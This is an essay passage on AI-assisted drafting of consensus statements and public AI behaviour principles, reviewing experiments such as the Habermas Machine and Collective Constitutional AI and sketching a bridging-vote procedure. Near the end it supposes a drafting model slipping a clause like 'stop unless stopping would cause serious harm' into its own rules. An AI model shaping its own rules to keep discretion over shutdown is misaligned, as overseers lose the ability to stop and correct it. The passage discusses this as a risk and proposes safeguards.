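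Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the model was just writing statements that anyone would like. In some rounds they left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. Those members rated their agreement with the resulting statement 0.47 points lower than the others did, though they rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the views of the particular people whose opinions the model was given.

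### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a set of statements that each represent part of the population. A single compromise statement on abortion would probably be too vague to tell anyone much. In an experiment added to the paper in 2024, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five statements from them. Another 100 residents rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

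With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure works as follows:

1. Look for a statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible, so that at least 20 people like it a lot.
2. Set aside the 20 people who are predicted to like it most.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

GPT-4o wrote the candidate statements and predicted the ratings. It was poor at identifying which 20 people might agree, so a clustering program first grouped people with similar views.

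The procedure is designed to meet a standard that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. A set of statements meets the standard if 20 people can be matched to each statement so that no group of 20 or more has a shared complaint. A group has a complaint if its members would all rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level, and all rate the statements they were matched to below that level. Fish and colleagues prove that the procedure always meets this standard if the drafting and the predictions are perfect. The proof does not cover the real system, because GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the 0-to-6 scale.

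In the second sample, 84 of 100 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings, compared with 78 for five statements that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for a representative set. That gap is small, and both figures are raised because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings. Most of the success came from GPT-4o's ability to describe common views on abortion without any special procedure.

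The result also does not show that people who disagreed came to accept the same text. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. The set describes the disagreement fairly but leaves the decision open. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a further vote on the machine's statements alongside ones that participants wrote. The group would adopt the machine's set only if no participant's statement revealed a shared complaint. The experiment did not include such a vote.

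### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave the group a chance to correct the draft. They named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. About five people privately wrote their opinions, and a version of Chinchilla used these to draft statements. As before, a reward model predicted each member's reactions, but this time the system converted the predictions into rankings and used them to run a simulated ranked-choice election. Members then ranked several of the winning drafts themselves and criticized the one that came first. The model revised that draft, and members ranked the new versions, then chose between the top draft from each round.

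*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that rankings have an advantage over scores because they record only the order of people's preferences. With scores, people can gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike something.

The study had 5,734 participants in several experiments. The table shows group agreement, which is the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points.

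| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference for the machine's statement over a human mediator's | 56% to 44% |
| Preference for the revised statement over the first one | 64% to 68% |
| Change in group agreement after machine mediation | about +8 points |
| Change after members only read each other's opinions | none |
| Groups in full agreement, before and after (one set of groups) | 22.8% and 38.6% |

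The human mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each winning statement, but they were not professionals. Groups also moved closer together in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The convergence may therefore come from having any mediator write a statement, in which case the machine's main advantage is that it writes one in seconds.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. People's own views still moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including minority opinions.

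Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Group agreement rose there too. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change, and good drafting made little difference there, as in the dispute on X over the Los Angeles vote count.

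The system also cannot check facts, so if the members are misinformed, it may write an inaccurate statement that they all endorse.

### Objections to drafting for consensus

Much of the criticism since 2024 is about whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two of the critics. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may work against people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the method of counting votes each build in an idea of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly answer this in their own paper, pointing out that a group can endorse a statement that lays out its disagreement if members think it is fair. But then high endorsement doesn't mean the group has agreed on what to do.

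People may also lose something when they write to a machine instead of talking to each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method gives people no chance to get to know each other. That loss matters less for Community Notes, where contributors already work separately.

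Prediction errors may also affect some people more than others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The simulated election would then get their votes wrong, and the program might discard the drafts they preferred before the group saw them. A real vote afterwards would let the group reject a bad draft, but it wouldn't restore the good ones already discarded.

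*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. This complicates Li and colleagues' claim that people care more about who evaluates a text than about who drafts it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments endorsed statements they knew an algorithm had written, but people who strongly objected to machine-written statements could have declined to take part.

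### A public vote on rules that GPT-4 helped write

Rules for AI assistants resemble political statements more than fact-checking notes, because people can disagree about them without anyone being wrong. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues developed such rules with the American public as part of an OpenAI programme. They ran the whole process three times, for medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

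First, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, wrote how they thought an AI assistant should behave, and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so software estimated the missing votes. A program then picked the answers with the most agreement across demographic groups. GPT-4 summarised these answers, wrote policy clauses from them, and estimated how well the original answers justified each clause.

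From this point people took over much of the work. The organisers chose which clauses to keep and revised them with advice from experts, such as doctors for the medical rules. Another 250 to 300 members of the public commented on the result, and the organisers revised it again. Finally, about 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole:

| Policy | Overall support | Support in the least favourable demographic group |
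|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |

At least 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported each policy, including the one on vaccines. Under one clause of the vaccine policy, the assistant should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two conflict. This support is good evidence that people across party lines can approve of specific rules for AI, even on a divisive subject.

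The vote is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4 drafts, because experts and organisers had already rewritten the text and voters had no competing version to compare it with. The vote also had no pass mark, so the process would not have removed a clause for low support. One medical clause stayed in the final policy with 63% support.

Support across demographic groups can also hide a division. If the 22% who didn't support the vaccine policy were spread evenly over ages, religions and parties, every group would show 78% support, even if those people all shared one strong objection. X's scoring model would be more likely to detect such a division, because it places people by their ratings rather than their demographics.

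### Anthropic's public constitution

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, also grouped people by how they voted. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collaborated on the project, which used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles called a constitution.

The organisers asked 1,002 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the organisers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered offensive or irrelevant. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, $A$ and $B$, and gave each statement $s$ a score:

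$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees with a statement. If 90% of each group agrees, the statement scores 0.81. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree, it scores 0.67. The organisers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing constitution contained. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

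*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that principles chosen by most participants would also govern those who disagreed. That is true, but the cut-off kept the larger group from imposing a principle that most of the smaller one rejected. Since neither share can exceed 1, a statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes a more technical criticism, that the process lacks formal guarantees of the kind found in voting theory.

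People, not a language model, drafted these principles. Participants supplied the statements, and researchers merged similar ones and reworded them by hand to fit the training method. Huang and colleagues tried to change as little as possible, and they describe no public vote on the new wording. Even small edits can matter, though. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which requires as much respect as possible when participants had asked only for respect.

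Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The first model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models performed about equally well in maths and language, and human raters found them about equally helpful. These results show that a company can train a working model on principles from the public, but they don't show whether the participants would have approved of how it behaved.

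### OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec

OpenAI gave a language model a larger part in the drafting but did not submit the resulting text to participants. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

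OpenAI then tried two ways of turning these disagreements into changes. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

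Like a simulated jury, the automated method selects wording by its predicted effect on agreement. But it tests a rule only through the rankings a model derives from that rule. A badly worded rule could pass if the model happened to interpret it as participants would have wanted, and another model might interpret it differently.

OpenAI's staff revised the proposals during an internal review, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The company says it did not check the final proposals with participants. In a February 2025 post, OpenAI had mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour. In the later project, people judged only example answers, and the company decided what the rules would say.

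### Principles drafted by models in 2026

A drafter given only rankings has to guess people's reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user types a nonsense sentence and gets two chatbot answers, both requests for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one. A model given only this choice might infer a principle about giving more detail, but the annotator wrote that the reason was that the shorter answer sounded dismissive.

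The Grounded Constitutional AI system starts from written reasons and from people's general statements about how AI should behave. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models rewrite these as principles, a program groups similar principles, and GPT-4.1 summarises the most typical wordings in each group. For the general statements, the grouping method is designed to keep less common values represented.

In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for widespread use. This comes close to letting people judge principles that a model has drafted, but the survey compares two drafting methods because a model wrote both constitutions. The program chose the general principles by how close their wording was to the centre of all the submissions, which Bell and colleagues call a "soft proxy for consensus". A typical wording isn't necessarily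 one that people with opposing views would accept.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, question whether a constitution should contain only what people agree on. They propose marking a principle as contested if informed people still disagree about values and the disagreement follows a division between social groups. The document would then contain a main version and one or more minority versions. The same body would draft all of them, so that the minority versions would be no worse written than the main one. They tested the process only in a computer simulation, where it remained stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the deciding body acted in good faith.

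In a full counterpart to AI-written Community Notes, a model would draft each principle, people with different views would rate its exact wording, and a rule would reject any principle that lacked support from both sides. The table shows how much of this each of the four projects with human participants did.

| Project | Who drafted the principles | How it looked for agreement across groups | Who judged the final wording |
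|---|---|---|---|
| Konya and colleagues | GPT-4, then organisers and experts | Support across demographic groups for the original answers | About 1,000 people, with no pass mark |
| Huang and colleagues | Participants, then researchers | Agreement in both opinion groups on the original statements | No public vote described |
| OpenAI | A reasoning model or a researcher, then staff | Focused on preferences shared across participants | OpenAI's internal review |
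| Bell and colleagues | GPT-4.1 models | Grouping that kept less common values represented | Survey participants, who compared constitutions |

None of the four did all of it, though Konya and colleagues came closest in 2023. They would have needed only a threshold to turn their final vote into a test that each clause had to pass. No AI company seems to have given the public that power over its rules. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major companies have explored democratic methods but have not adopted them in any meaningful way. OpenAI changed its Model Spec in response to public input but kept the right to decide which changes to make.

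## Using the same division of labour to draft AI behaviour principles

Li and colleagues end their 2025 proposal for AI note writers by calling Community Notes "a potential foundation for pluralistic AI alignment", which means getting AI systems to act in ways that people with different values can accept. They expect personal AI assistants to tailor more and more information to each user's beliefs, and they see bridging as a way to counter this. They give the alignment idea one sentence and don't say how it would work.

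### What others have made of the idea

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, has taken this approach furthest. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang objects that a few companies decide in private how AI systems should behave, and presents Community Notes as a better model. Companies would publish their rules clause by clause, and an assistant could cite the clause behind an answer. Communities would also have their own assistants, trained with RLCF to give answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

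Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where 447 residents who mirrored the population met in groups of ten to discuss AI-generated scam advertisements. According to Tang, new laws won unanimous support in parliament within months. This suggests that a varied group can agree on a policy, but Tang doesn't describe a model drafting the proposals or a bridging vote selecting them.

Tang also works with X on Collaborative Notes, and likens the people who rate them to a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Tang reports that the people who run Community Notes find its ratings very useful for training Grok. For example, one side talks about the environment in terms of climate justice and the other in terms of a biblical duty to care for creation, and Grok could learn to write something that appeals to both sides.

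Training of this kind changes how a model writes, but it doesn't produce a rule that people can read. People can argue about the wording of a written principle and check whether a model follows it, even in situations that no rater saw. The drawback is that a person or a model has to interpret the principle.

Voting on principles also doesn't make a model follow them. That still takes training and testing. In the online discussion *Plurality and 6pack care*, one commenter raises a similar objection to Tang's programme, that it doesn't solve the core problem of aligning AI. Tang replies that the programme addresses how to keep many loyal systems from conflict, which is a separate problem from keeping a single system loyal.

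The design below is a sketch that combines parts of Community Notes, Supernotes and the Habermas Machine. No one seems to have published or tested this combination.

### From public views to a draft rule

Suppose an AI company needs a principle for requests that are legal but risky, such as a user asking for a plan to go a week without food. Some people think the assistant should respect an adult's decision, and others think it should protect the user. The procedure would have seven steps:

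1. Organisers ask a broad sample of people how the assistant should respond, and why. X gets similar material free from users' requests and volunteers' notes, but the organisers would have to run a survey.
2. A language model drafts 100 versions of the principle, each from a different selection of the answers, as in Supernotes. Any capable model can do this, so X has no advantage here.
3. Another model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate each draft. X has millions of public ratings for training such a model. Nobody has a comparable record for principles.
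4. Software removes drafts that are unclear or wouldn't change how a model behaves. X's filters look for problems such as dead links and abuse, so the organisers would need a new one. It could show several models two answers and ask which fits the draft better, with the option to abstain if the draft doesn't apply. Bell and colleagues use a similar test, with one model, to score some of their principles. If the models often abstain or disagree, the draft is probably too vague.
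5. Organisers pick three to five drafts that differ in substance, including some by people. For notes, Li and colleagues propose grouping similar texts and showing raters a small, diverse set, so that raters don't face "five variations of the same argument".
6. People rate each draft, and a program computes its score with X's formula. The program is public, but X also has raters who keep coming back and whose rater factors it already knows.
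7. Raters criticise the leading draft, the model revises it, and they vote again. X does something similar with Collaborative Notes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that the Habermas Machine's cycle of drafting, voting and criticism could run for more than the two rounds its developers used.

Speed matters less than on X, because a principle can wait until 200 people have rated it. If the penalty for having few ratings equals five imaginary raters, as in the earlier example, it lowers the score of a principle with 200 ratings by only about 2%.

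### Why the vaguest draft wins

Suppose raters judge three drafts. The raters form two equal groups, one that puts the user's freedom first and one that puts the user's protection first. As before, $\mu$ is 0.2, rater intercepts are 0 and rater factors are +1 or −1, so a draft's score is the average of the two groups' ratings minus 0.2.

| Draft | Freedom group | Protection group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
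| A: "Help with any legal plan and add no warnings." | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| B: "Help with a legal but risky plan, and state the main danger once." | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| C: "Respect people's choices and care about their wellbeing." | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

All three pass the threshold of 0.40, and bridging correctly places B above A. But C ranks first, even though it constrains the model least. Each group approves of C because each imagines the behaviour it prefers. An assistant could claim to follow C whether it wrote the fasting plan or refused to.

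The pressure toward bland notes can make notes vague too, but readers can see when a note contains little information. The problem with a vague principle is hard to see until a model has to apply it, and then the model or its developer makes the decision that voters were supposed to make.

Surveys on real principles suggest this would be a common problem. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss language model, describes a survey on the eleven articles of a Swiss AI Charter, in which the article on AI identity and limits won 95.8% approval. With approval that high, it is hard to distinguish a good draft from a mediocre one by a vote. The researchers learned more by asking people to rank the articles by importance. Knowledge and reasoning standards ranked far ahead, and long-term sustainability ranked near the bottom. But ranking wouldn't solve the problem with C, because both groups might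 rank it first.

Another approach is to let the public agree on broad objectives and leave the details to experts. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya et al., 2024) tested this on three kinds of mental health prompts. The researchers used bridging to find objectives that at least 96% of the US public supported, give or take two points. Mental health experts then wrote rules for achieving them. Automated scores of a model's answers, based on those rules, correlated closely with experts' own judgments (0.84).

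This works well when people agree on the aim and experts know how to reach it. In the fasting example, people disagree about the aim itself, but that isn't clear from the wording of C. Handing C to a doctor would let the doctor settle a dispute about freedom and protection, even though the public had voted only for a sentence that leaves that dispute unresolved.

### Rating the behaviour as well as the wording

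A better remedy is to have raters judge how models behave under each draft. Two models from different developers answer the same set of test requests under each draft. Raters then see the answers without knowing which draft produced them, so they can't simply rate the draft's wording again.

Suppose the two groups rate a fasting plan without warnings 0.9 and 0.3, a plan with one clear warning 0.7 and 0.7, and a refusal 0.2 and 0.7. These answers score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.25. Under A, both models write the plan without warnings, and under B, both write the plan with one warning. Under C, the first model writes the plan with one warning and the second refuses.

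| Draft | Wording | First model's answers | Second model's answers | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the lowest score decides, B wins and C fails. Both models are needed, because C would have tied with B under the first model alone.

OpenAI acknowledged the need for such a check after its survey on the Model Spec. It wrote that to find out what people really wanted, it would have to ask them about each proposed change and how that change would affect the model's behaviour. It also noted that participants had judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

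Bell and colleagues' results show that people may learn little from reading principles one at a time. Participants who rated single principles supported those from the two competing constitutions about equally, averaging about 4.4 out of 5 for use across the United States. But when other participants compared the whole constitutions for that use, 40 of 51 chose the one based on people's reasons and values, and 10 chose the one a model had inferred from choices alone. People most often cited factual accuracy as the reason for their preferences, although the principle about it ranked only tenth of 20 when rated individually.

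Bell and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The version trained on the preferred constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other version. The two had scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. A full procedure would therefore also need a vote on the finished list, since no single principle shows what the list leaves out.

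Rating behaviour is expensive. Testing three drafts of a principle on two models with ten requests produces 60 answers, which take 3,000 ratings at 50 per answer. Rating the wording takes 600 if 200 people rate each draft. Rating both for 95 principles, the number in Anthropic's public constitution, would take 342,000 ratings, about three times as many as in Li and Bakker's field test on X. A large company could afford this for an occasional revision, but a small community probably couldn't.

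### The missing rating history

All these scores depend on identifying each rater's group. A new panel has no past ratings from which to infer the groups, so the program can't distinguish support across groups from a large majority in one group.

De and colleagues could estimate the viewpoints of their Supernotes participants with ten divisive notes because X's data already showed how those notes divided raters. Nobody has a comparable set of principles, so organisers would have to create one. They could ask 1,000 people to rate the same 50 statements about AI behaviour, fit the scoring model to the 50,000 ratings, and keep the ten statements that divide people most clearly. Later recruits would rate only those ten before they voted on drafts.

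*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) already provides some useful data: about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 sensitive prompts, with ratings from OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people. Participants saw up to 20 prompts and rated six criteria for each on a scale from −10 to 10, so one person could give as many as 120 ratings. If each person's ratings can be linked, researchers could look for lasting divisions in what people want from AI.

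The data would still be only a partial substitute. An average of about 17 people contributed to each prompt, and many criteria, such as citing trials of universal basic income, apply to only one subject. Hitzig and colleagues averaged the ratings and warn that their shortened set of criteria often reflects the dominant views among participants. When they used the criteria to score new answers, individual people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor this weak should be used only to remove the worst drafts, and human raters should make the close decisions.

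A person's written opinion could supply some of the missing information. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five other statements on it. A language model's scores matched their ratings better when the model had seen more of what each person wrote. Organisers already need such opinions for drafting, so using them again would take little extra work. However, 42 people and one subject are not much evidence.

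Recruiting X's contributors, whose rater factors are known, might be simpler, but those factors closely track left and right, and people may disagree about AI along other lines. Suppose 80% of raters on both the left and the right belong to the freedom group. Draft A's average rating is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 on each side. A program that separates raters only by left and right detects no disagreement and gives A a score of 0.60, ahead of B's 0.50. If the program can separate the freedom group from the protection group, A's score is 0.45, which puts B ahead.

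Bridging can therefore turn into a majority vote without anyone noticing if it uses the wrong factor. Organisers would also have to test whether one factor, which was enough for notes, can capture disagreements over how an AI should behave.

### No fact to check against

A contributor who doubts a note can check its source, but no source can settle whether an assistant should help someone fast for a week. When opposing raters agree on a note, one likely reason is that the note is right, but their agreement on a principle may only reflect a shared preference or blind spot.

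Acceptance arguably matters more for a rule than for a fact. Bell and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. On this view, support from opposing groups helps justify a rule. Some disputes about principles also depend on facts that researchers can check, such as whether a warning makes people act more safely.

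This reply is weaker for people who have no real say in the vote, such as children, people in countries outside the survey and minorities too small to affect a rater factor. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) also argues that Anthropic's constitution lacks the connection to a political community that would give it the legitimacy of law. A panel recruited by an AI company would have much the same weakness, even if its voting worked well.

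Support across viewpoints is therefore a good reason to adopt a default that people can live with, such as one clear warning about a risky plan, but a poor reason to remove a protection that a small group depends on. OpenAI makes a similar distinction and is less likely to adopt changes the public proposes to higher-ranking rules in its Model Spec.

### A model that drafts its own rules

A model that drafts AI principles may be writing rules for itself or its successors, whereas a model that drafts fact-checking notes about a flood has no connection to the flood. According to LawAI, companies may use such principles to generate training data, guide a model's reasoning or grade its answers. A slight tendency in the drafts could carry over into the next model, which might then draft the next set of rules.

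This can happen without the model having a hidden plan. For example, a principle might say "Stop when a person tells you to, unless stopping would cause serious harm." People on both sides might find the exception sensible, but it lets the model judge when to disobey. If all 100 drafts come from one model and contain the exception, raters can't choose a version without it. Bridging won't reveal the problem because the groups don't disagree about the exception.

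The current model can also influence the rules by shaping the views that organisers collect. Bell and colleagues compared comments on models' answers with statements about what people want from AI in general. Safety-related words appeared in 2.5% of the comments and 10.7% of the general statements, and fairness-related words appeared in 0.7% and 11.5%. They attribute this to people rarely mentioning problems that the model already avoids. Rules drawn only from comments on answers could therefore omit protections that a later model still needs.

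The strongest reply is that people still vote and can read the exception before they accept it. This is easier than finding an error in a note that shows up only when they check its source. Organisers could also use models from several companies, ask a separate model to flag every clause that gives an AI more discretion, and have people write the rules on shutdown and human oversight themselves.

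Including human drafts matters most, because raters can vote down a bad clause but can't add a missing one by voting. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. In repeated description games, when AI agents made up a small share of a group, they adapted to human conventions and helped people agree. When they made up a large share, the group again reached strong consensus, but it moved toward norms that the agents had written. The effect may be weaker here because those agents took part in the games, whereas a drafting model would have no vote. The finding is still a good reason not to fill the pool with machine drafts.

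### Who chooses the questions

X lets users request notes, but an AI company that ran its own drafter could choose every topic, test request and model. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received. A company might hold a fair vote on how its assistant should handle questions about fasting, but never ask raters whether the assistant may recommend the company's own products.

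Letting outsiders submit drafts and topics, as they can submit notes on X, could reduce this power. A proposal in Lawfare includes a button for flagging an AI's answer, so that a court-like body can review possible violations of the AI's rules. The flags could also show which subjects need a new principle. Organised groups might submit flags in bulk, so the number of flags alone shouldn't decide which subjects are addressed first.

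Tang responds that communities don't have to accept a company's list, because anyone can hold a local assembly and tune a local model on the result. In the online discussion, Tang cites gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that lets a community write and change its own code of conduct in plain language. This gives control to communities with the skill and money to use it, but it doesn't help people who rely on a large company's default assistant. They would have similar control only if the company opened the drafting to outsiders and committed in advance to adopting what passes.

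Such a commitment would carry more risk than X's rule for notes. A bad principle can affect every conversation it covers, while a bad note affects only the readers of one post. X can also hide a note when new ratings lower its score, but deleting a principle doesn't retrain a model that has already learned from it. Public opinion may also shift soon after a vote. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many teams in the programme saw opinions change often, even from day to day. A principle should therefore need a higher score than a note, pass two votes several weeks apart, and expire unless raters renew it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* already describes a process for changing individual parts of the document, so a company could replace one failed rule without reopening the others.
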